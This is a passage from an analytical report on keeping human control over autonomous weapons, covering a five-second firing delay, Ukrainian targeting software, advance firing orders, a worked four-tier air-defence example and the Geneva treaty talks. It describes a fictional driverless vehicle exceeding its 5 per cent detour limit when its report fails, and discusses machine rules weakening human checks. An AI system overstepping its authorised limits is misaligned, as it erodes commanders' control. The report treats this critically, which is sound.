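| Vehicle on a road | 15 m/s | 75 m |
| Fast attack boat | 20 m/s | 100 m |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | 250 m |
| Fast anti-ship missile | 900 m/s | 4,500 m |

In five seconds, the boat approaching the officer's ship would come 100 metres closer, which hardly matters if her ship detected it several kilometres away. With a missile, the same wait would use up about a third of the 14.5 seconds available in the earlier example of a ship with a low radar.

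Lack of time justifies exempting weapons that intercept grenades fired at tanks from the five-second minimum, but a propeller-driven drone first seen 10 kilometres away takes more than three minutes to arrive. A better reason to exempt weapons that shoot down such drones is that the drones, like mortar shells, have nobody on board.

The proposal leaves open whether the weapon fires or waits if the operator does nothing, which is the difference between Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes. *Hands on the Trigger* treats human approval as the normal arrangement, but the basic rule requires only that time pass. Congress would also have to decide whether each target gets its own five seconds. If ten recommendations arrive together and their clocks run at the same time, the operator has half a second for each.

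### Evidence from drivers

According to Viteznik, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and then the gains shrink. She takes these figures from research on drivers resuming control of automated cars, a task she considers a close civilian equivalent.

*Hands on the Trigger* cites an experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), reported in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips, between one and 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own, without having to take control of a car.

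Participants counted the cars more accurately when given more time, up to about seven seconds, and placed them more accurately up to about 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, probably because people have to find the cars before they can watch how they move. The seven-second figure therefore applies only to counting. A weapons operator may need less time to judge speed, since a radar display can show it as a number.

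The three-second figure has less support. In a pilot study, seven people watched traffic scenes and pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the minimum was three. In the main experiment, participants remembered the cars' lanes better after three seconds than after one, but longer clips didn't improve their memory further. Neither result shows that judgement is impossible in less than three seconds.

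Lu and colleagues declined to recommend a general figure because the time people need depends on how complex the traffic is. They also warned that their results might be too low because the participants came from an engineering university, the traffic was simple, and nothing distracted them. Participants' sense of whether they had had enough time was a poor guide to how well they did, which is a reason not to rely on operators to report feeling rushed.

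Other studies tested drivers who actually had to take over:

- In a simulator study by Mok and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues summarise, few drivers given two seconds avoided a hazard safely. Drivers given five or eight seconds did much better.
- *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes handing control back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to anticipate it as well as people who had been driving all along.
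- A Dutch road-safety institute, in SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, reports a study of drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet. With four seconds' warning they looked at 29 per cent of the hidden hazards, and with six seconds at 47 per cent.
- Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers under no pressure took anywhere from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to EE World.

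Five seconds seems to be enough for many people to avoid an obvious danger, but too little for most to notice a hidden one. An operator checking a machine's recommendation has the harder task, because she has to notice what is wrong with a label the system has already given the target. Training would help, and so would watching the target before the recommendation appeared, but she also has to work out whether people are enemies, which drivers don't have to do.

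### Evidence from combat identification

Viteznik also cites research by two Canadian defence scientists in which a delay of about ten seconds made people worse at telling friends from enemies (Bryant and Smith, 2011, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*). She treats ten seconds as the point beyond which waiting does real harm, so five seconds looks safely short.

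Two experiments, with 24 volunteers each, used a modified computer game. The volunteers guarded a checkpoint and had to shoot enemy soldiers but spare friendly ones. In the first experiment, they had a rifle light that identified friendly soldiers in some rounds of the game and a map of friendly positions in others. Both aids helped them hit more enemies and shoot fewer friendly soldiers.

In the second experiment, the map sometimes showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. The volunteers still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they also shot many more friendly soldiers. Warning the volunteers about the delay made no difference.

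The ten seconds was therefore the age of the information, not the time people had to decide. Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times, and they called their choice of ten seconds somewhat arbitrary, so their experiment can't show when a pause becomes too long. It does suggest that the operator's display should keep updating during the five-second minimum, so that she doesn't approve an attack on a place the target has left.

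Viteznik's military example is also doubtful. She says the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew fired despite having about 12 times the proposed minimum.

Five seconds is a reasonable guess, but the cited research does not establish it as a threshold. *Hands on the Trigger* weakens the case for it by claiming that an operator with ten seconds or less can't assess a recommendation and override it. Viteznik answers that the minimum would make a correction possible but wouldn't guarantee one.

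### Ukraine and the limits that are not physical

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, describes how people in Ukraine are under pressure to give up decisions even when the target is slow. Many of its figures come from Ukrainian officials and commanders, so they are better evidence of what kinds of pressure exist than of exactly how strong they are.

Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People check the targets and decide where to send scarce munitions, and the software doesn't fire weapons. A question in the piece is when exhausted analysts stop really checking and approve whatever the software recommends.

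A five-second rule would do little about that. One analyst could spend five seconds on each of the week's 12,000 targets in less than 17 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 2,000 hours, a full 40-hour week for 50 analysts. The problem is a shortage of analysts, and an army can comply with a minimum of a few seconds without hiring more.

Ukraine is short of soldiers as well as analysts. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators off the battlefield. He plans to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country in the near term, and ultimately wants full autonomy. Remote control already protects operators while leaving the decision to them, so full autonomy would mainly save labour. In late 2025, armed ground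 robots held front-line positions for 45 days under remote control.

Jamming is a harder problem, because a person can't approve anything over a broken link, however slow the target. *Hands on the Trigger* calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, but also the situation in which mistakes are hardest to stop. If an operator has chosen a vehicle and loses contact as the drone dives, the five seconds may already have passed, and the drone is only finishing an attack she approved. But if the drone has to search for a new target after losing contact, nobody can review its choice. A commander could have drones abandon the attack in that case, or use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Abandoning attacks would waste drones, and the cable would shorten their range.

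Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is closer to ordinary missile defence. It destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Viteznik's rule would probably exempt it, since its targets are munitions. The Cipher Brief piece argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. It also says that full autonomy remains rare and that most systems use automation for tasks such as navigation and final guidance.

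One way to tell these limits apart is to ask what would give people more time.

| What limits the time | Example | What could give people more time |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres | Almost nothing once it is in the air |
| Staffing | Thousands of possible targets a week | More analysts or fewer recommendations |
| Communications | A drone that loses its link | A more reliable link, or choosing the target earlier |
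| Competition | An enemy vehicle that may fire first | Detecting it from farther away, or accepting more risk |

A brigade at half strength can't just hire 50 analysts, so a staff shortage can constrain a commander as much as a physical limit. But a shortage can end when recruits arrive or the attack slows down, while a tank crew will need automatic protection from grenades for as long as tanks face that threat. Permission to skip human review because of a staff shortage should end when the shortage does.

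### Objections and replies

Critics could object that five seconds is too short for judgement. Viteznik replies that it is only a minimum. Commanders could require longer where there are many civilians, where the target is ambiguous or where the attack would be hard to reverse. *Hands on the Trigger* calls time necessary but insufficient, and also asks for better training and for displays that show the reasons for a recommendation. Even so, a legal minimum can become the normal amount, because a manufacturer that has to provide five seconds has little reason to design for 15.

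More time also doesn't help when all the available information is wrong. In 2009, Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in a long battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the targets were enemy fighters, so he gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos says software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. His mistake is stronger evidence for the need for better information than for trusting human judgement.

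Software trained on examples can give wrong answers with high confidence in surroundings unlike those in its training data, and no operator is likely to catch such an error in five seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* gives the example of Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in images. Its early training images came largely from Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until it had images from there. The paper therefore proposes a second rule requiring suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before winning a contract. This rule could prevent more errors than the five-second delay, because experts would have months rather than seconds to look for faults.

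Waivers could also become routine. A commander under attack has good reason to use one, and the published proposal, like Directive 3000.09, sets no expiry date for waivers. It does require whoever removes the human review to justify doing so and tell Congress. Legislators could then count the waivers, but a single waiver for a whole theatre of war could exempt almost all the attacks the rule would otherwise cover. Limiting the area each waiver covers would make such a broad exemption harder.

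The remaining objection is that an opponent may not wait. Viteznik accepts that the five seconds would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia attacked at machine speed. She replies that they already cope with delays in their data and communications, and that the rule has exemptions for urgent cases. The comparison with existing delays is weak, because the five seconds would be added to them, and old data contributed to the mistakes in Bryant and Smith's experiment. A better argument is that the delay is short. According to The Cipher Brief piece, AI and cheap drones have cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from days to minutes. Five seconds is less than 2 per cent of a five-minute process. It could still decide a duel between two tanks that see each other at the same moment, but a commander would have a good case for a waiver in such duels.

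## Orders written in advance: designs for rules and tiers

Viteznik's five-second minimum exempts weapons that stop incoming missiles. For those weapons, people have to make their judgements earlier, in an order that the machine carries out, such as an Aegis doctrine statement. Three newer proposals set out what such an order should contain, how much freedom it should leave the machine, and who should be accountable for the result.

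### Directives, intent and executable rules

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive, in which a commander would record what an autonomous system may do when people cannot step in. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which a patient can sign to tell doctors which treatments to withhold once the patient can no longer decide. Before signing a control directive, the commander would work with the system in trials and simulations. For a fast weapon, the simulation would run slowly enough for the commander and a team of legal and technical advisers to work through each decision.

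Devitt lists nine things for the directive to cover, including the system's capabilities and weak points, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, and the records it must keep. Another item makes the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander responsible for the behaviour he or she authorised. The list has no separate heading for an expiry time or a limit on shots, though both could come under the mission's parameters. Devitt leaves the actual limits to each country.

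Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and patients cannot foresee every turn. Devitt replies that people can limit what a machine does, and that the machine will not reconsider the agreement. But a directive does not limit the attacker, who can still change tactics. There is also a moral difference, because a patient agrees to his own treatment, whereas a weapon's directive can endanger people who never agreed to it, such as the passengers on a misidentified airliner.

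*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's term but gives the machine more freedom. It builds on mission command, a practice in which many Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve and why, then let them work out how. In the paper's fictional example, a commander orders a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital under cover. The vehicle must report back if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards.

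Hepworth and colleagues count the detour as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. An air-defence battery that behaved the same way after losing its link would fire at a target outside its orders, and approval afterwards would come too late for anyone it hit, so a lost link should never widen a weapon's permission to fire.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, instead turn the order into code. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture is mainly for AI agents in business, but the paper has a section on defence. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and attaches rules to its paragraphs. Each rule specifies a condition, what the machine may or may not do, and what notice it must give. A named officer approves the plan. A checkpoint then tests each action before it happens and allows it, refuses it or refers it elsewhere for a decision.

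In the design Blycha and colleagues describe, the most urgent rules run on a dedicated chip inside the machine, so they still apply if the link to headquarters fails. The plan sets the area, the period and the kinds of target, and the machine has no authority beyond them. The paper illustrates the design with a search-and-rescue drone and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, so it offers no evidence that the design would work in missile defence.

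They also expect to add software that learns from the officer's past decisions. This software could refuse more acts or refer more of them to a person, but it could not permit anything the written rules forbid. The plan would also limit the extra refusals, which matters just as much in missile defence because a wrong refusal can let a missile through.

If too many referrals reach the officer, the architecture narrows what the machine may do or requires a second approver. Either change would weaken a defence during a saturation attack, and an attacker could trigger it by creating many doubtful tracks.

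| | Advance control directive | Meaningful human command | Autonomy Under Law Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commander who signs the directive | The commander sets the aim and limits, and the machine chooses the method | The officer who approves the plan, whose rules then settle most acts |
| Record | The directive, the machine's internal processes and its surroundings | The orders, the machine's reports and a log of the mission | The version of the rules, the result of each check and a digital fingerprint of the data |
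| What the machine may refuse | Anything outside the directive | Nothing specific, but it can offer alternatives and ask for guidance | Any act outside the rules |
| Who answers for errors | The commander who signed, a higher commander, and the manufacturer for its part | The commander, within a system of accountability for the whole unit | The named officer |

### Actions that nobody can take back

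Software that defends computer networks often has a list of actions it may take without asking, such as disconnecting a suspicious computer or blocking an address. This list is sometimes called an action envelope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much freedom such software should have: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse the action, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary.

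Some security software already does well without supervision. Ghanem cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which the finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws without human help and produced acceptable repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. If a repair is wrong, an engineer can usually restore the old version.

Missile defence is urgent enough to justify automation, but a shot soon becomes irreversible. A Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight for only a few seconds, after which it may have killed someone.

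Most of the steps before the shot are reversible, however. A machine can turn a camera towards a track, send an IFF request, sound a siren and aim a launcher without doing lasting harm. A sensible envelope would always leave those steps to the machine and reserve the strict conditions for the launch. This works only if a ready launcher does not fire by itself the way Patriot's did in 2003.

A stricter proposal would never let an AI model's output directly trigger force. If that means a person must approve every shot, it rules out automatic defence against the fastest raids. A looser version would also allow shots triggered by a fixed rule about things a sensor measures, such as speed and height. The model could then warn an officer or give a reason to hold fire, but could not cause a shot. Blycha and colleagues are more permissive and would let whoever writes the order count a model's assessment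 towards the decision to act.

Neither version of the stricter proposal would have saved the Tornado, because people wrote Patriot's criteria and a crew approved the shot. Banning AI triggers addresses the unpredictability of learned models, but a badly written rule or an unquestioning operator can do the same damage.

### A worked example: an air base with four tiers

Suppose an air base has a radar, an infrared camera, a rapid-fire gun with self-destructing shells, and interceptor missiles. Friendly fighters use its runway. Each tier below keeps the permissions of the tiers before it, and when a tier ends, the base returns to the tier it was in before. The figures are invented.

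| | Tier 1: single shots | Tier 2: shells | Tier 3: one raid | Tier 4: closed sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any track an officer judges hostile | Automatic gunfire at shells and rockets that will land on the base | A group of tracks that an officer marks as one raid | Automatic fire at approaching tracks faster than 200 m/s and below 500 m, with no IFF reply, that radar and camera both classify as missiles |
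| Area | Within 40 km | Within 2 km | Within 30 km, on the raid's side of the base | One sector out to 25 km, closed to friendly aircraft |
| Expiry | 24 hours | 12 hours | 10 minutes | 30 minutes, with a maximum of 2 hours a day |
| Shot limit | 2 interceptors per approval | 1,500 gun rounds | 16 interceptors | 12 interceptors |
| Who may activate it | Duty officer | Base defence commander | Duty officer | Base commander and air traffic control together |
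| What ends it early | Duty officer switches the weapons off | Friendly aircraft within 5 km, or a radar fault | The raid is over, or one track proves friendly | An overdue friendly aircraft, an IFF fault, or a lost link to air traffic control |
| Log | Sensor data, officer's name and reason for each shot | Predicted path of each shell, and rounds fired | Tracks in the group, and how long the officer took | Conditions each track met or failed, including tracks that drew no fire |

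Tier 4 needs two separate approvals, as Blycha and colleagues suggest for certain kinds of attack. Getting two approvals for every shot would take too long in missile defence, but there may be time to get them before switching on a tier.

An ordinary raid begins while the base is in tier 2. The radar detects six cruise missiles 30 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, and the duty officer wants to hit them at 10 kilometres. Tracking takes five seconds and the interceptors' flight takes 11, which leaves her 64 seconds to decide. That is less than 11 seconds per missile, too little to judge each one separately, so she judges the raid as a whole. She checks that no friendly aircraft are due from that direction, marks the six tracks as a raid and activates tier 3. The computer then fires two interceptors at each missile.

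If each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, those 12 will stop all six missiles about 78 per cent of the time. Any surviving missile takes another 40 seconds to reach the base, so there is time for a second attempt. The limit of 16 leaves four interceptors, enough to fire two more at each of two survivors, which raises the chance of stopping the whole raid to about 99 per cent. A limit of 12 would have ruled out a second attempt. Whoever sets a shot limit should do this arithmetic beforehand.

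Later that night, the base commander expects a larger attack, so he and air traffic control activate tier 4 for the eastern sector. After ten minutes, a single track enters the sector at 230 metres per second, 300 metres above the ground, with no IFF reply. It could be a cruise missile or a damaged fighter with a dead transponder. The radar's software classifies it as a missile, but cloud blocks the camera, so the track does not meet the rule and the system refers it to the duty officer. Air traffic control then reports that a fighter is overdue, and tier 4 ends.

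The officer has about 49 seconds if she wants to hit the track at 10 kilometres. If she waits until it is 5 kilometres away, she has about 76 seconds but loses most of her chance of a second shot. The siren can sound at once, and she can use the time to try the emergency radio frequency and look for any sign that a pilot is preparing to land.

The order needs a default for when she still cannot tell. In this example the default is to hold fire, because nobody has approved the shot. That protects a pilot but could get people on the base killed, and an attacker who learned of the rule could send single missiles that imitate a returning jet. The base commander should weigh those risks when writing the order, while there is time to agree an emergency signal with the pilots.

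On a clear night, the camera might have made the same mistake as the radar, and tier 4 would then have fired before air traffic control called. Ghanem has a measure of how far two programs share their mistakes, which would suit the radar and camera too:

shared-failure ratio = share of the first program's own errors that the second misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the second misses

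Suppose the radar's software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 100 for a missile, and the camera's software misses one in ten planted errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one friendly aircraft in 1,000. But if the camera misses half of the errors the radar actually makes, both will be wrong about one in 200, which is five times as often. Engineers can estimate this ratio in tests, and the base commander should see it before approving tier 4.

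### Gaps, blame and creeping permission

People who write rules never foresee every case. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Blycha and colleagues accept that their checkpoint does not constrain anything the rules leave out.

In tier 4, an omission could make the rule miss a threat or cover something harmless. A new missile that flew at 600 metres would get no automatic response, but the officer could still decide to fire at it. A friendly aircraft that met every condition would be in far more danger, because the base would fire before anyone decided to. People writing a rule should therefore spend most of their effort looking for harmless things that satisfy it.

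Simulations can help with that search. Devitt describes a tool that adds sensor errors and communication delays to a war game, and testers could use something similar to see how the tiers behave when IFF fails. Someone also has to act on the test results, which nobody did with Patriot before the 2003 war, so an order should name the person responsible for doing so.

Critics also doubt that a commander can be responsible for acts he could not predict. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility lend this doubt some support, since they require a free choice, enough knowledge and consequences that the person could reasonably foresee. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine's actions may not always be predictable, and propose using constraints to shape its choices instead.

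But a commander does not need to predict each shot. The base commander can know that in tier 4 the system will fire no more than 12 interceptors, in one sector, within half an hour, even though he cannot know which tracks will appear. If he has also seen the error rates, it is fair to hold him responsible for accepting that risk. It would be unfair to hold him responsible for a fault the manufacturer hid from him, so Devitt's separate entry for the manufacturer is useful.

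Naming a single officer also risks blaming someone whom the system left without real understanding or control. Devitt calls such a soldier a "cooked apple". Hepworth and colleagues prefer holding the whole unit accountable, which suits accidents with many causes, such as the Patriot shootdowns. But this may leave nobody in particular with a reason to fix the rule. The tier table offers a compromise, because different people answer for activating different tiers.

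Higher tiers also tend to become normal, as Patriot's automatic mode did after 1991. An expiry time does little to prevent this if renewal is easy. A commander who could renew tier 4 every half-hour could keep it on all day with only 48 signatures, so the example sets a daily maximum. In a longer attack, a higher commander could raise that limit, but would have to sign for it. Someone outside the base should also check how many hours the base spends in each tier.

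One feature of the Autonomy Under Law Architecture could speed up the creep. If an officer consistently approves the same kind of act, the learning software can propose a rule that allows it without referral, and the officer needs to approve that rule only once. This would save time with routine payments, but an officer with automation bias also approves the same thing every time. The new rule would then remove a check because people had stopped doing it properly. Before any such change to a weapon's rules, a higher commander should review whether the earlier approvals were correct.

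### Two theorems and the claim of impossibility

Rice's theorem and the Fischer-Lynch-Paterson result, both from computer science, are correct, but neither shows that this kind of control is mathematically impossible. A more radical objection relies on them to argue that it is.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about what programs compute, regardless of how their code is written. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of this behaviour and others do not, no general procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property. No checker can therefore correctly determine, for every possible weapon-control program, whether it would ever launch at an aircraft with a civil transponder code.

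Engineers can still prove that one particular program is safe, despite the theorem. They can also write firing rules in a restricted language that makes proofs easier, or use a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe, though this means rejecting some safe ones. The tier 4 rule can be reduced to nine yes-or-no conditions, six about the track and three about the sector, the time limit and the shot limit. These have 512 possible combinations, and a computer can confirm almost instantly that only one leads to a launch.

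A simple rule can also control complicated software that nobody fully understands. A separate program checks each launch the software proposes against the rule. As long as the software has no other way to fire, nobody has to predict everything it might propose. The check cannot establish that the radar and camera are right about the track, so a fighter that both classify as a missile could still pass. This is a measurement problem, unrelated to Rice's theorem.

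In an asynchronous computer system, every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, so a computer cannot tell a slow partner from one that has stopped working. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published a proof that if even one computer in such a system may stop, no method without random choices can guarantee that the rest will agree on a decision.

Several batteries on such a network therefore cannot be guaranteed to always agree during an attack on which battery fires at which missile. They can still use methods that never produce conflicting decisions but may sometimes stall, methods that use random choices and reach agreement with probability one, or methods that rely on a known limit to message delays. Delays on real networks often stay within such a limit, so engineers can set a deadline for replies and specify what each battery does if none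 arrives.

Orders issued beforehand avoid much of the difficulty, because batteries that already hold the same order do not have to agree on it under attack. The commander could give each battery its own part of the sky. If messages stopped, each battery would keep to its part and return to a lower tier when its permission expired. The drawback is that a battery might run out of interceptors while its neighbour still had plenty.

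The 1985 result assumes that messages eventually arrive, but a jammed message may never get through. A commander who withdraws permission to fire therefore cannot be sure that the battery has received the order. If the permission has an expiry time, it ends even if the order is lost, provided the battery's clock is working.

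## Treaty talks: limits on targets, places and duration

The base commander in the four-tier example limited automatic fire to one sector, half an hour and 12 interceptors. No treaty requires countries to set such limits. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. An expert group has already given them a text to start from, and most of the limits in it apply before a weapon detects anything.

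### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to automatic weapons as to any others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties in an attack. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants and attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

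Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties in the most detail. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but customary law binds them to the basic principles. The protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence, so the duties apply when a ship fires at a suspected missile.

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. People still bear the legal duties, but they have to carry them out before the weapon selects a target. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate told the Geneva experts in September that the protocol's rule on precautions concerns expected effects and anticipated advantage. Singapore's delegate added that the law doesn't demand perfect prediction. A commander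 can therefore make a lawful judgement when switching the weapon on, provided the forecast holds until the weapon is switched off.

Forecasts get worse the longer the period they cover. Suppose a civil aircraft strays into the base's closed sector once every 200 hours on average. The chance that one appears during half an hour of automatic fire is about one in 400, but over a whole day it is about one in nine. A commander who leaves the system on all day also needs someone who can spot a stray aircraft and stop the weapon in time.

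Additional Protocol I also requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Software complicates this review, because an update can change what a weapon fires at without changing the weapon's appearance. Under the Geneva experts' draft, states should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

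These duties protect civilians, as well as enemy fighters who are wounded or surrendering. They generally don't protect a force's own pilots from its mistakes. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and USS Gettysburg's attack on two American jets therefore probably didn't violate distinction, and a treaty based only on this law would have done little about them directly. The law does protect civilians such as the passengers on Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752.

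### Who answers for a mistake

The expert group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), keeps responsibility with states, the parties to a conflict and individuals, who cannot transfer it to a machine. States would have to use these weapons within a responsible chain of command, train the people involved and investigate incidents that may have been unlawful. The draft does not mention developers.

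The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because it answers for what its forces do whether a person decided to fire or a program fired automatically. But it may pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in its 1996 agreement to compensate the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655.

Convicting a commander of a war crime is much harder, since the prosecution must normally prove intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. An officer who honestly mistakes an airliner for a fighter usually lacks the necessary intent. An officer who switches on automatic fire knowing that airliners regularly cross the sector has a weaker defence. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule is hard to apply to a gun, which can't commit a crime, so the decision to activate the gun is a better basis for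 a charge.

An operator should be held responsible for what she could have done differently. She is partly to blame if she chose the wrong mode or ignored a clear warning. But if she had six seconds to decide and her screen showed the wrong label, punishing her would not correct the label.

Developers are the hardest to hold legally responsible. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the American government and companies that had worked on Aegis, but an appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the shootdown was a combat activity. A treaty could require states to make suppliers disclose known faults, which would help commanders before an accident and investigators after one.

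Panama's delegate argued in September that human control is necessary partly so that courts can establish who is legally responsible. Naming a person at each stage would help courts do this, but only if that person had real information and authority.

### The limits in the Geneva text

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets the definition if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, as an Aegis crew does in a doctrine statement.

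The central requirement in the draft is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The amount and timing of human involvement can vary with the situation, as long as the weapon's use and effects comply with the law. In den Bosch had already asked countries in 2025 whether people could exercise this control before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Most of the measures in the draft work that way:

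- People limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.
- They confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.
- The system can't significantly change its mission without human intervention, even by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate it in good time, or it can destroy or disable itself.

These are outer-loop controls. Only the last one could stop an engagement already under way, and even that may be too slow for a gun firing at a missile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, pointed out in September that the measures set no maximum area or time. A country could allow automatic fire for 30 minutes or 30 days if it could show that it still controlled the effects.

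One proposed amendment would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Like "human in the loop", the amendment is ambiguous about the period it covers. Singapore is right if "operation" means a single engagement, but if it means the whole time the weapon is on, a captain who can switch it off between attacks arguably complies.

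By then the chair had changed the wording to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because some readers might take the older phrase to require constant supervision. Bangladesh worried that indirect control might become remote or merely procedural. The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than Israel does, agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. So even a leading supporter of a treaty does not claim that the law requires a human decision on each shot.

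The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report. The organisation says it no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In den Bosch had also deleted a paragraph that restricted making and transferring unlawful weapons. He explained in a United Nations transcript that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties.

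If states still have to anticipate a weapon's effects, they need to know how often it makes mistakes, so leaving out reliability matters less than it seems. But an explicit reliability requirement would have made it easier to demand test results.

### Would Phalanx comply?

Phalanx almost certainly counts as an autonomous weapon under the group's description, even if its crew leaves it in manual mode. Before the group adopted the description, In den Bosch said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the deciding factor is what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The description therefore has no general exemption for defensive weapons, unlike Directive 3000.09, although the December draft allows for excluding certain types later.

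Being on the list wouldn't make Phalanx illegal. The table applies the December limits to the gun in automatic mode, and the answers are inferred from how it works.

| Limit | Alone on the open ocean | Near other ships or air routes |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Probably acceptable, because few harmless things nearby could pass its tests | Doubtful, because a friendly jet or a light aircraft might pass them |
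| Area | The captain can keep the full 5.5-kilometre range of the bullets clear | Missed rounds could hit another ship |
| Duration | The captain can set a time limit by order | The limit needs to be shorter, because traffic changes quickly |
| Number of engagements | The magazine, with about 20 seconds of fire, is a crude limit | The same limit, which could still allow more than one mistaken engagement |
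| Deactivation | The crew can switch it off between attacks | The override may come too late, and the solid rounds don't self-destruct |
| Changes to its own mission | None, because it follows fixed rules | None |

The same gun could therefore comply in the Pacific but not in the Persian Gulf. The captain would have to add limits the machine lacks, such as using the gun only when no civil aircraft are due and setting an arc in which it may not fire. When USS Jarrett's gun fired at chaff in 1991, four rounds hit an American battleship. If they had hit a civilian tanker instead, investigators would have had to ask whether the captain had taken feasible precautions.

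C-RAM, the land version, would comply more easily when it fires only at rockets and shells, because they carry no people and its own shells explode before they land. Trophy also fires at a narrow class of targets within a very small area, but its crew would still need to account for people walking beside the tank. Interceptors in orbit would have most trouble with the perimeter, since they circle the whole Earth. A government could instead limit them to missiles rising from named regions.

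### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July version of the report as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. It also recommended keeping the ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

The first addition would ban weapons that a person's presence or approach can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers who are surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. The ban would have little effect on missile defence, because a profile for a military aircraft represents an object, even though a pilot is inside.

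The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude civilian objects that become targets because of their use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal use. A weapon that still classified the bus as a target could kill ordinary passengers.

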